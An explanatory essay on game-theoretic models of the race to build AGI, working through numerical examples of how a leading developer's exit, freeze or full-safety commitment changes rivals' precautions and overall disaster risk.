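# How a leader's restraint changes rivals' safety in race models

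## The question and the parts of a race model

A race model is a simple game-theory model of developers who compete to finish a powerful technology first, and who can each go faster by taking fewer precautions. Researchers use such models to study the contest to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes as AI that matches the most competent people at most cognitive tasks. Narrow AI works only within a particular domain, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. Race models usually start with developers who all keep racing. In the case considered here, the leader, meaning the developer in front, decides to build only narrow systems, a decision called narrow-only restraint. The question is what the laggards, the developers behind the leader, then do about safety.

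People tend to have one of two opposite intuitions about how a leader's restraint affects rivals' safety. On the relief view, developers skimp on precautions because a competitor is ahead or close behind, so a leader that stops removes part of the reason to hurry. Rendall and his co-authors reason this way about states. They argue that an American push to reach AGI first could provoke a race with China, which in their judgement does not yet seem set on one, and that such a race would worsen safety practices on both sides. They therefore want the United States to work on safety unilaterally as well as by agreement.

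On the temptation view, a leader that stops gives the laggard a reason to race recklessly. A laggard with no hope of winning gains nothing by skipping tests, but once the leader stops, skipping a few might decide who wins. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calls this outcome "Subversion". In its model, two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) or to pause. Subversion occurs when the frontrunner pauses because it fears a catastrophe, while the laggard races because it sees a small window for overtaking.

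The two views contradict each other less than they seem to, because they apply to different kinds of lagging rival. A leader's restraint could plausibly relieve the pressure on a rival that was already cutting corners to keep up, but tempt a rival to start cutting corners if it had been careful only because it had no chance of winning.

The question became practical in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on risk could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to taking only the first of three steps on its own, which was to give outside evaluators employee-like access. He left limits on speed to coordination among companies and governments. Critics of unilateral slowdowns object that rivals will overtake whoever slows down. The American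 Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank quoted by Roussel and colleagues, warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Amodei partly agrees. In a sequel that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, since in his view authoritarian states must not build AI first. But he also conceded that being ahead "accelerates the field", which is the same idea as the relief view, applied to a leader that pushes ahead instead of holding back. By 1 December Anthropic had put off the initial training of its next model from November to January, and Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, wondered whether anyone else would do the same. These measures are much milder than narrow-only restraint, but they raise the same worry about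 rivals.

### A race in numbers

The scoring rule in the following example comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the first paper to model the AI race formally. The figures are illustrative.

The race has two developers, a leader with a capability of 1.5 and a laggard with 1.3, so the lead gap is 0.2. Each picks a safety level, which in general can be anything from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). To keep the example small, each chooses either 0.7 or 1. Safety slows a developer down. A developer's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the developer with the higher score finishes first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its system works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

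Finishing first with a safe system is worth 1, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody, whoever causes it. That leaves the value of coming second to a rival whose system turns out safe, and this is where enmity comes in. Enmity measures how bad a rival's safe victory is for a developer, from 0 (no loss at all) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The loser gets 1 minus the enmity. Set it at 0.5 and the four possible races look like this:

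| Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Scores (leader, laggard) | First to finish | Disaster risk | Value to leader | Value to laggard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5, 0.3 | Leader | 0% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.5, 0.6 | Laggard | 30% | 0.35 | 0.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8, 0.6 | Leader | 30% | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.8, 0.3 | Leader | 30% | 0.7 | 0.35 |

Suppose both developers begin with full precautions. The laggard expects 0.5. By dropping to 0.7 it would overtake the leader and expect 0.7, so it cuts corners. The leader's value falls to 0.35, but it can regain the lead, and 0.7, by cutting corners too. The laggard would then still come second and expect 0.35 if it returned to full precautions. Neither developer can now gain by changing its own choice alone, so their choices form an equilibrium. Armstrong and his co-authors describe the process that leads there as a ratchet,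 in which each team reduces its precautions a little in response to the others' reductions.

Both developers end up worse off than when they started, the leader with 0.7 instead of 1 and the laggard with 0.35 instead of 0.5. They cannot stay at the better outcome because the laggard gains by leaving it.

Safety in the example also depends on enmity and the size of the lead. If enmity is below 0.3, the laggard expects more than 0.7 from letting a careful leader win, so the temptation disappears. If the lead gap is above 0.3, the laggard cannot overtake even a leader that takes every precaution, so the leader can take them all without losing its lead.

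Some games have more than one equilibrium, so the payoffs alone do not determine the outcome. Roussel and colleagues give the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together, so meeting at either shop is stable. Something similar may hold for AI firms. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a contest between two firms under the threat of a disaster. It finds that when the danger is small relative to the profit from continuing, a firm prefers to continue whatever its rival does. When the danger is large, a firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival also stops. The paper quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who answered "I think so" at Davos in January 2026 when asked whether he would back a pause that all his competitors joined. For firms with such preferences, the outcome depends heavily on what each expects the other to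 do.

The models differ most in how they treat the disaster. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, it can happen only at the finish, and only the winner's precautions matter. In *Racing to Ruin*, the danger comes from pushing the technology further, so there is no new risk once everyone stops. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a later paper by the same two economists, instead makes the danger depend on how far the most capable firm is above a safety threshold. The threshold roughly represents the state of alignment research and institutional readiness, and it rises at its own steady rate. A leader that pauses above it continues to endanger everyone until the threshold catches up.

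Not every race model treats the danger as shared. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reproduces a two-company game in which Unsafe development always has a higher payoff in the current round, 2.4 against 1.0 when the other company is Safe and 2.0 against 0.6 when it is Unsafe. The company with more progress at the end wins a prize of 100. The only drawback of choosing Unsafe is a private risk that builds up over the rounds. A laggard that gambles in such a game mainly risks its own future, so the game is a poor guide to a catastrophe that would strike everyone.

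The size of the disaster also matters. Armstrong et al. assume that losing to a rival is at worst as bad as a catastrophe. Roussel et al. allow the cost of a catastrophe to exceed the value of winning. This gives a state a reason to prefer losing safely to winning dangerously, which makes a pause possible in their results.

### Three forms of restraint

"The leader stops" can mean several things in a model, and the laggard's best reply is different for each.

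Under a full-safety commitment, the leader stays in the race but takes every precaution, even if that slows it down. In the example, its safety level stays at 1 and its score at 0.5. The laggard cuts corners, finishes first and expects a payoff of 0.7. Disaster risk is 30%, the same as when both cut corners, so the leader's commitment changes only who wins. The pause that Roussel and his co-authors study is also a full-safety commitment, despite its name. A state that pauses in their model has a safety level of 1, against 0.85 for a state that races, and it can still win.

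Exit means that the leader drops out for good. The laggard then has no rival and gains nothing by hurrying, so it takes every precaution and expects a payoff of 1. Disaster risk falls to zero, although a third developer close behind would give the laggard a new rival to worry about. Stopping is also irreversible in *Racing to Ruin*, which makes that model the closest to exit, but a firm that stops there still earns money from the technology it has already built.

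A freeze lies between exit and a full-safety commitment. The leader holds its capability where it is and can resume later, as a pausing firm can at any moment in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. Suppose the laggard thinks the leader will return with probability *q* and take every precaution if it does. A careful laggard gets 1 if the leader stays away and 0.5 if it returns, for an expected payoff of 1 − 0.5*q*. A laggard that cuts corners gets 0.7 either way, so cutting corners is better when *q* is above 0.6. Below 0.6 the freeze works like exit, and above it like a full-safety commitment.

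The prospect of the leader's return can make a rival more or less reckless, depending on how the leader would race. A leader that came back ready to cut corners would score 0.8 and beat the laggard whatever the laggard had done. Cutting corners would then gain the laggard nothing, so it would do best to be careful and hope that the leader stayed away.

Narrow-only restraint is either an exit or a freeze, depending on whether the leader could resume. It fits a full-safety commitment badly, since a leader that builds only specialised systems is no longer trying to win the race to AGI. A company that has only announced a policy still has its chips, its training staff and its last general model, and may need only months to start again. Its rivals would be foolish to plan as if it had left the race, so a freeze is the better description. Exit becomes the better one if a law binds the company,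 if its general-AI researchers have left, or if the frontier has moved so far that returning would be pointless. A freeze probably becomes an exit gradually as know-how goes stale. At any given moment, the laggard's conduct depends on its own estimate of the chance that the leader will return, which may differ greatly from what the leader privately intends.

### Speed, care and total risk

People arguing about restraint often confuse three outcomes: how fast the rivals go, how careful each of them is, and the disaster risk, which is the probability that the race ends in catastrophe, whoever causes it. The example above makes them easy to confuse because a developer in it can speed up only by cutting safety. In general, a rival can also speed up by hiring more people or buying more chips, without dropping any safety tests.

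The objection that rivals will overtake a firm that slows down alone concerns speed, and it may be correct without showing much about danger. Suppose, using the safety threshold from *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, that the leader's capability is 10, the laggard's is 6 and the threshold is 8. A racing firm gains one unit a year, and the threshold rises by half a unit. If both firms race for four years, the leader reaches 14 and the threshold 10, so the frontier goes from 2 units above the threshold to 4. If the leader pauses while the laggard races, the laggard draws level at 10 after four years, as the critics predict. But the threshold has also reached 10, so the danger is gone by the time the laggard catches up. This example does not cover what the two firms do next.

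A leader's exit can also raise total risk even when it makes the laggard more careful. Suppose the leader has a safety level of 0.9 and is on course to win, while the laggard has a safety level of 0.6. If only the winner's precautions count, disaster risk is 10%. Now the leader exits, and the laggard, with less to fear, raises its safety level to 0.8 and wins. The relief view is right that the laggard becomes more careful, but disaster risk doubles to 20% because the new winner is less careful than the leader was.

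Slowing the race does not guarantee a lower risk of disaster either. Under the full-safety commitment in the earlier example, the winning score drops from 0.8 to 0.6, so AGI arrives later, but the disaster risk stays at 30%. Who wins is a separate question, which these models represent through enmity. Amodei does not want authoritarian states to get there first, and he considers this important enough to rule out stopping altogether.

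## The basic contest, before and after the leader stops

The earlier example allowed each developer only two safety levels. In the full model, any number of teams can race, and each can choose any safety level from 0 to 1. Armstrong and colleagues released the model in 2013 through the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University. The scoring rule and payoffs are the same as in the example, and enmity, *e*, is the same between every pair of teams.

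In the full model, each of the *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. The larger µ is, the more ability counts compared with risk-taking. When µ is large, teams usually differ so much in ability that skipping precautions rarely changes the winner. When µ is close to 0, the teams are nearly identical, and in the only equilibrium no team takes any precautions. At µ = 1, a team that drops every precaution gains as much as the difference in capability between the best and worst possible teams.

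Armstrong and his co-authors compared races with different numbers of teams but did not study a leader that stops. The figures below for exit and full-safety commitment are calculations from the published formulas, not results of the paper.

### How teams choose their precautions

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability. Call the leader's safety level *s* and its lead over the closest laggard *g*. The laggard can finish first only by skipping enough precautions to close the gap, which means a safety level below *s* − *g*. A winner's expected payoff equals its safety level, so overtaking is worth at most *s* − *g* to the laggard. Coming second is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is enmity, because the leader's system is safe with probability *s* and the laggard then gets 1 − *e*. The laggard therefore gains nothing by overtaking as long as *s* is at most *g*/*e*. The leader chooses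 the highest safety level that meets this condition, which is *g*/*e*, or 1 if *g* is larger than *e*.

In the earlier example, the lead was 0.2 and enmity was 0.5, so the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the disaster risk is 60%. The risk was 30% before only because neither developer could go below 0.7. If both were at 0.7, the laggard could take the lead by dropping to just under 0.5, the leader would have to respond, and both would keep cutting safety until the leader reached 0.4. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), which extends the model to races that involve luck, also gives the laggard's safety level as the leader's multiplied by 1 − *e*, which is 0.2 here. At that point the laggard's expected payoff is 0.2 whether or not it overtakes.

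A third team further back doesn't change this, because it would have to skip even more precautions than the runner-up to finish first. A leader that is safe from the runner-up is therefore also safe from every other team.

When each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it cannot respond to the lead gap. Its safety level is then *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again with a maximum of 1. More capable teams take more precautions because they are likely to win anyway, so cutting precautions would mostly raise the risk of causing a disaster themselves. With three teams, an enmity of 1 and µ = 1, the rule is *x*/3, so even the most capable team possible has a safety level of 0.33.

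In the last case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and his co-authors acknowledge that this may seem unusual, but they think it is close to the situation in AI research, where organisations know what resources they have but not how hard AI is or which route leads to it. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* times *e*. The cut also makes a disaster more likely in the one race in *n* that the team would have won without it. These two effects balance at a safety level of µ/(*en*), which every team chooses.

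The paper's best-known result is that information makes the race more dangerous. With three teams and both µ and enmity at 1, the average disaster risk is 67% if teams know nothing about capabilities, and 75% if they know either only their own or everyone's.

### Exit when capabilities are public

When the leader exits, the runner-up becomes the new leader and the third team becomes its closest rival. The winner's safety level now depends on the gap between those two. Exit therefore reduces disaster risk only if the runner-up's lead over the third team is larger than the original leader's lead over the runner-up. The table shows two races with an enmity of 1, where the winner's safety level equals its lead.

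| Capabilities | Winner's safety, all racing | Disaster risk, all racing | Winner's safety after exit | Disaster risk after exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.3 | 70% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.5 | 50% |

In the top row, the leader was comfortably ahead of two closely matched laggards, and its exit leaves them to compete with each other. In the bottom row, two strong teams were forcing each other to cut corners on safety, and when one exits, the other can be more careful.

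At an enmity of 1, a laggard takes no precautions while it trails, since 1 − *e* is zero. The runner-up in the top row therefore becomes more careful after the leader exits, and its safety level rises from 0 to 0.1, although disaster risk goes up. At an enmity of 0.5, the same runner-up becomes less careful. Its safety level drops from 0.3 behind a leader at 0.6 to 0.2 after the exit, and disaster risk doubles from 40% to 80%.

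The change is starkest when no rival can threaten the leader. Suppose the capabilities are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. The leader is ahead by 0.6, so it takes every precaution and there is no risk of disaster. The runner-up would not benefit from skimping on safety either. If the leader exits, the runner-up is only 0.1 ahead of the third team, so its safety level falls to 0.2 and the risk of disaster rises to 80%.

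The temptation view also predicts this outcome, but for a different reason. The runner-up cuts corners because the third team is a close competitor, which did not matter as long as the leader was going to win. If the third team did not exist, the runner-up would respond to the leader's exit by taking every precaution, so the vacant first place alone does not make it reckless.

Averaged over all possible capabilities, the leader's exit does not change disaster risk in a race of three or more teams. When capabilities are random and every value is equally likely, the gaps between neighbours in the ranking all have the same distribution. The runner-up's lead over the third team is therefore as large, on average, as the leader's lead was over the runner-up. With three teams and both µ and enmity at 1, average risk is 75% both before and after the exit. Exit lowers the risk in half of all races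 and raises it in the rest.

This is consistent with the finding in *Racing to the Precipice* that extra teams always increase the danger when capabilities are public. If a team picked at random leaves the same race, average risk falls from 75% to 67%, but only because the runner-up is sometimes the one to leave. When it leaves, two gaps merge into one, which doubles the leader's average lead and reduces the risk to 50%. The risk stays at 75% if the last team leaves, because nobody was responding to it, and it still averages 75% if the leader leaves.

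With only two teams, exit removes the risk entirely, as in the earlier example, so much depends on how many serious contenders there are. Roussel and colleagues defend modelling the race to superintelligence as a contest between two states, arguing that computing infrastructure and talent are highly concentrated. If they are right, a state that exits leaves one careful developer behind. If the contenders are firms, there are more of them, and the outcome depends on the gaps among the laggards.

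The neutral average also depends on the assumption that every capability is equally likely. A team's exit is likely to increase the risk if that team alone has pulled away from a tight pack, and to reduce it if the team has pulled away with one other.

The model gives every pair of rivals the same enmity, but enmity can differ between pairs. After the leader exits, the relevant enmity is the one between the runner-up and the third team. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead of the runner-up and its enmity towards the runner-up is 0.8, so its safety level is 0.375. The runner-up is 0.2 ahead of the third team. If those two are equally hostile to each other, the new winner's safety level is 0.25, so the exit reduces safety. If their enmity is only 0.4, the new winner's safety level is 0.5, so the exit increases safety. When a state stops racing against an adversary, the two remaining competitors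 might be adversaries or allies of each other.

Rivals can also reduce enmity deliberately. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a pledge by AI firms to donate a share of any extremely large profits to good causes. Losing the race is then less bad for a firm because the winner keeps less, and this lower effective enmity lets the winner take more precautions. For example, a runner-up that leads by 0.1 after an exit, with an enmity of 0.8, has a safety level of 0.125. If every remaining firm pledged half the prize to causes whose funding it regarded as 40% as bad as a disaster, the paper's formulas give an effective enmity of 0.5 and a safety level of 0.2. The gain is modest because the gap is small. The pledge also takes effect only once all competitors have signed, so a departing leader cannot bring it into effect alone.

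### Exit when capabilities are secret

If teams know only their own capabilities, the result depends on what they learn when the leader leaves. Suppose the most capable of three teams leaves, and everyone learns its capability and that it was the highest. The other two now know that they each face one rival instead of two, and that this rival is less capable than the team that left. Each raises its safety level from *x*/(2*e* + 1) to *x*/(*e* + 1), whatever its capability.

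So every remaining team becomes more careful, as the relief view predicts. But the new winner is less capable than the old one, and in this version of the model less capable teams take fewer precautions. If enmity is 0.5, the leader's capability is 0.8 and the runner-up's is 0.5, then while everyone races the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the runner-up's is 0.25. After the leader exits, the runner-up's safety level rises to 0.33, which is still below the leader's 0.4, so the risk of disaster rises from 60% to 67%.

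A runner-up with capability 0.7 would have ended up at a precaution level of 0.47, and the risk would have fallen to 53%. At this level of enmity, the leader's exit leaves risk unchanged if the runner-up has three quarters of the leader's capability. On average the runner-up has only two thirds, so exit raises average risk from 62.5% to about 67% with µ = 1. At an enmity of 1, exit leaves risk unchanged if the runner-up has exactly two thirds of the leader's capability, so average risk stays at 75%. With any larger number of teams, exit also raises average risk at every enmity below 1 and leaves it unchanged at 1, as long as µ is small enough that no team reaches full precautions.

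A team's exit lowers disaster risk on average only when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Each team then responds only to the number of rivals, so any team's departure makes the remaining teams more careful. The table gives the average disaster risk in all three cases, with three teams and µ = 1.

| What teams know | Enmity | All three racing | After the leader's exit |
|---|---|---|---|
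| Everyone's capability | 1 | 75% | 75% |
| Everyone's capability | 0.5 | 53% | 53% |
| Only their own capability | 1 | 75% | 75% |
| Only their own capability | 0.5 | 62.5% | 67% |
| No capability | 1 | 67% | 50% |
| No capability | 0.5 | 33% | 0% |

The bottom two rows are the least realistic cases for a leader that stops. A team that does not know its own capability does not know that it is the leader, and its rivals cannot learn anything from its exit. A developer that stops because of what its own systems can do knows its capability, so one of the other rows applies.

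### A leader that stays in the race and takes every precaution

With two teams and public capabilities, if the leader commits to full safety, the laggard can win by setting its own safety level just below 1 − *g*, where *g* is the lead gap. Winning this way is worth 1 − *g* to the laggard, while letting the careful leader win is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. The laggard therefore overtakes if the lead gap is smaller than enmity, and otherwise does not compete. When it overtakes, disaster risk equals the lead gap, because that is how much safety it gave up.

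The table compares this with an ordinary race at an enmity of 0.8.

| Lead gap | Disaster risk, both racing | Disaster risk, leader committed | Leader's payoff, both racing | Leader's payoff, committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 87.5% | 10% | 0.125 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 62.5% | 30% | 0.375 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 37.5% | 50% | 0.625 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 1 | 1 |

The commitment makes a close race much safer. Two nearly equal teams would otherwise push each other down to almost no precautions, but a laggard facing a fully careful leader can win by giving up only a little safety. With a larger lead, the commitment makes the race more dangerous, because the leader would have been fairly careful anyway and now loses to a laggard that gave up much more safety to win. The risk is the same with or without the commitment when the lead gap is *e*/(1 + *e*), which is 0.44 here, 0.5 at an enmity of 1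 and 0.33 at an enmity of 0.5. Beyond a gap of 0.8, the leader can take every precaution and still win, so it loses nothing by making the commitment.

Small gaps are more common than large ones when capabilities are random. With µ = 1 and an enmity of 0.8, the commitment therefore cuts average disaster risk roughly in half, from 59% to 30%. In the earlier example, the commitment didn't change the risk when the only options were 0.7 and 1. If the laggard can choose any level, however, it settles just below 0.8, and the commitment cuts disaster risk from 60% to 20%.

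When the leader commits, the laggard chooses a higher safety level at every gap below the enmity, even where total risk rises. At a gap of 0.5, its safety level rises from 0.125 in an ordinary race to 0.5.

Committing itself usually leaves the leader worse off. At an enmity of 0.8, the leader benefits only if its lead is below about 0.14. In such a close race it would probably have caused a disaster by winning, so it prefers to let a fairly careful rival win. At an enmity of 1 the commitment never helps the leader, because a rival's victory is worth nothing to it. A leader that is going to lose the race anyway also does better by exiting than by committing, since its rival then has nobody to beat and takes every precaution. Exit gives the leader 0.2 in every row of the table, more than commitment gives it at any gap where the laggard overtakes.

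All this assumes that the laggard believes the leader's commitment. At a gap of 0.1, a laggard that still expects an ordinary race sets its safety level at 0.025. If the leader then quietly takes every precaution, the laggard wins and the chance of disaster is 97.5%, which is worse than if the leader had made no commitment.

A close third team can also undo the benefit. With the earlier capabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety level in an ordinary race is 0.375 and disaster risk is 62.5%. If the leader commits to full safety, the runner-up could beat it with a safety level just below 0.7. But the runner-up also has to stay ahead of the third team, which lowers its safety level to 0.125. Disaster risk rises to 87.5%, the same as if the leader had left.

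### Luck, and what a stop reveals

In the 2013 model, even a slight lead guarantees a win. Emery-Xu and colleagues replaced this with a contest in which a higher score only improves a team's chances, by an amount that depends on a parameter called decisiveness, written *m*. At *m* = 6, a team ahead by 0.1 wins about 65% of the time, and a team ahead by 0.3 wins about 86% of the time. At *m* = 0 the outcome is pure chance, and as *m* grows without limit the contest approaches the 2013 model.

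Luck changes how information affects safety. When states know where their rivals stand, they compete less if they are far apart but cut safety drastically to win if they are close. The second effect is stronger in highly decisive races, which agrees with the 2013 paper's warning about high enmity. In less decisive races, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge, because a small advantage no longer guarantees victory and neither side gains much by cutting safety. In the example plotted by Emery-Xu et al., with an enmity of 0.9 and µ = 1.44, the switch comes at *m* = 6. Complete ignorance, where states do not know even their own capability, is no more dangerous than private knowledge at any level of decisiveness.

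Luck also weakens the laggard's temptation to overtake a careful leader. The model's payoffs imply that a laggard will match a leader committed to full safety if *m*, multiplied by enmity and by the leader's chance of winning when both take every precaution, is at most 1. At an enmity of 0.8, this holds for *m* up to 2.5 when capabilities are equal, and up to just under 2 when the lead gap is 0.3. In races this uncertain, the leader's restraint is enough to make both sides fully careful.

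At *m* = 6 it is not enough, but the commitment still helps in a close race. With a gap of 0.3, disaster risk is about 51% if both sides race and about 23% if the leader commits. However, a distant laggard is no longer guaranteed to be harmless. With a gap of 0.9, the original model gives a disaster risk of zero. When luck affects the race, the laggard keeps a safety level of about 0.4 and wins about 15% of the time, so the disaster risk is about 9%. Cutting corners does such a laggard little harm, because it bears the consequences only if it wins, which is unlikely.

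A leader that stops may well reveal something about its capability, by explaining its decision or by showing outsiders the system that worried it. Under a full-safety commitment, the laggard can then work out how much safety it must sacrifice to win. A laggard that overestimates the leader could cut far more safety than it needs to, so accurate information may prevent some recklessness. A laggard that learns it is further behind than it thought may also drop out. But one that learns it is closer has a new reason to try to overtake the leader.

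After an exit, the leader's capability matters less than how the remaining teams compare with each other. An announcement by the departing leader gives them only an upper limit on one another's capability, unless they can use it to judge their own progress. But the announcement can also show that the technology works and roughly what it takes to build it. Emery-Xu and his co-authors link this kind of certainty to decisiveness, using the atomic bomb as their example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb, and funding for safety fell relative to funding for performance. If a leader stopped and explained that general AI was now clearly within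 reach, it could push its rivals' race in the same direction.

Another of their historical cases shows how secrecy can intensify a race. In the 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated the size of their missile force, and in 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles against 4 Soviet ones, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and his co-authors think that credible information about Soviet capabilities might have prevented the race. By contrast, the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 was public, and the two sides were close in the race. The United States gave its delayed satellite project new priority and launched its own satellite four months later. These cases illustrate the model but do not test it. Emery-Xu and his co-authors chose them to fit its categories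 and concede that decisiveness is hard to measure, and the leader did not stop in any of these races.

They also consider what happens if the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's, as when both sides conduct dangerous tests along the way. The more the loser contributes to the risk, the more dangerous the race becomes, partly because each side gets less of the benefit of its own caution. A leader that drops out therefore lowers the risk by ending its own dangerous tests, even if the remaining rivals do not change their behaviour.

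### Time, learning and the value of finishing early

Armstrong and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their 2016 *AI & Society* paper that the model's results could guide policy if they persisted in more realistic models. For a leader that stops, the most important simplification is that the model leaves out time. Each team chooses its safety level once, and then the race is over. The model therefore cannot represent a freeze, because the leader has no later moment at which to resume. Capabilities are also fixed, so a laggard cannot catch up by working longer. Fudenberg and Koh, by contrast, let firms choose how fast to develop at every date. Roussel and his co-authors also use a single-round model, but they expect that if time were included, a state would pause until the gain from extra safety fell below the gain from pre-empting its rival. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of when states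 deploy risky technologies, the laggard can hold back until it has caught up or gamble before then.

The model also has no time in it, so it leaves out any benefit of delay. In the race with capabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, the leader's exit raises disaster risk from zero to 80%. But a team with a capability of 0.3 would presumably need much longer to build AGI than one with 0.9. In the meantime, researchers might find easier ways to make AI safe, governments might agree on rules, or the leader might return. The 80% figure would be right only if none of this happened.

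A commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, objected that a lab's investment in safety may change radically over time, and may rise sharply if its leadership comes to believe that the lab's own work poses an existential risk. A frontrunner's decision to stop could convince them. In the model, a laggard responds only to the change in its competitive position, not to the leader's reasons for stopping.

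The set of competitors is also fixed, apart from the leader's departure. Emery-Xu and his co-authors take entry into the race as given and note that most states have never tried to build nuclear weapons. The leader's exit might attract newcomers, who would narrow the gaps again. Its chips and researchers might also go to its rivals, whose use of them depends on how many firms remain. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites research in which a fixed pool of resources shifts towards speed when it is split among more firms.

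Finally, the date on which a team finishes has no effect on its payoff in the model, so a team without rivals takes every precaution, however long that takes. In practice, an early finish may be valuable even if nobody else is close, because a developer earns money from its products and its investors want returns. Suppose that full precautions would delay a lone developer by ten years, with partial precautions delaying it in proportion, and that the prize loses 8% of its original value with each year of delay. The developer's expected payoff at safety level *s* is then *s*(1 − 0.8*s*), which is highest at 0.625, so it would accept a 37.5% chance of disaster even with no rival. If the yearly loss were 5% or less, it would still take every precaution.

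## Models in which a trailing rival gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models two states that compete over many periods to be first to gain a strategic advantage from a risky technology, learning about it as they go. Unlike in the basic contest, the trailing state can hold back to see whether it catches up. The draft, dated November 2022, is marked preliminary, and no later version seems to have been published.

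### Waiting, learning and deploying

Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which both states can see. At the end of every period, a state below level 3 moves up one level with fixed probability α. In each period, a state can wait or deploy the technology. A state at level 2 can deploy either the most capable version it knows how to build or a less capable version that it understands better. A state at level 1 can build only the less capable version, and does not understand it well. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can win with no risk of disaster.

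Below level 3, the risk of disaster depends on how close a state is to the limit of its knowledge. Deploying the most capable version it can build causes a disaster with probability δ0, and deploying the version one step below causes one with a lower probability, δ1. The level 1 version is therefore dangerous when a state at level 1 deploys it, and much safer when a state at level 2 does. Stafford and colleagues illustrate this trade-off between capability and safety with President Eisenhower's decision to let American commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons if Soviet forces invaded. This made it easier to stop an invasion quickly, but Eisenhower knew it also made an accidental nuclear war more likely.

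A deployment can also fail harmlessly, and the race then continues. This happens with probability σ1 for the less capable version and σ2 for the more capable one. The draft calls 1 − σ1 "low-tech performance", which is the chance that deploying the less capable version ends the race in victory or disaster. If both states deploy in the same period, the more capable version takes effect first, and two equally capable versions are equally likely to go first.

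The winner gets a payoff of 0 and the loser gets −*e*, where *e* is enmity. If there is a disaster, both sides get −1. Enmity is below 1, so each state would rather lose than cause a disaster. The only downside of waiting is that the rival might finish first.

### The frustrated but capable laggard

In the draft's Proposition 2, whether a gap is riskier than a tie depends on enmity multiplied by low-tech performance, *e*(1 − σ1). The gap has the leader at level 2 and the laggard at level 1, while the tie has both at level 2. If the product is at most 2δ1, neither carries any risk. Between 2δ1 and a higher threshold, τ, the tie is riskier, and above τ the gap is riskier. Risk here is the risk of disaster over the whole race, in the safest equilibrium if there are several. The proposition covers cases where δ1 is low, δ0 is intermediate, and learning is either slow or fast enough.

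The lower threshold comes from comparing waiting with deploying early. If two tied states both wait until one masters the technology, each has an even chance of winning and expects to lose *e*/2. A state that instead deploys the less capable version has probability 1 − σ1 of ending the race and avoiding that expected loss, but probability δ1 of causing a disaster. Deploying is therefore worthwhile only if (1 − σ1)*e*/2 > δ1, or equivalently *e*(1 − σ1) > 2δ1.

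A laggard at level 1 faces a similar choice, but with a higher risk of disaster (δ0 instead of δ1). It also stands to lose more by waiting, because the leader will then probably win. Roughly, it gambles when low-tech performance multiplied by its expected loss from waiting is greater than δ0.

The table uses the values from the draft's plot of this result (δ0 = 0.11, δ1 = 0.01, σ2 = 0.75 and α = 0.01), with low-tech performance set at 0.14. Percentages here and in the rest of the section are calculated from the models' rules unless the text credits them to a paper.

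| Enmity | Leader, when ahead | Laggard, when behind | Disaster risk with a gap | Disaster risk with a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Waits | Waits | 0% | 0% |
| 0.15 | Waits | Waits | 3% | 7% |
| 0.5 | Deploys the less capable version | Waits | 7% | 7% |
| 0.9 | Deploys the less capable version | Gambles | 41% | 7% |

The laggard starts to gamble at an enmity of about 0.8, and the danger jumps at that point. At an enmity of 0.5, the tie is riskier, as the proposition predicts, but by less than a tenth of a percentage point. In this example, whether the laggard gambles affects the danger far more than whether the race is close.

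Only a desperate state would gamble on these terms, because its deployment has a 14% chance of ending the race, including an 11% chance of disaster. Stafford and his co-authors therefore describe the dangerous laggard as frustrated but capable. They compare it to a runner who is too far behind to win honestly but close enough to win by taking a short cut. A runner who is level with the leader has a fair chance without cheating, and one who is much further behind gives up.

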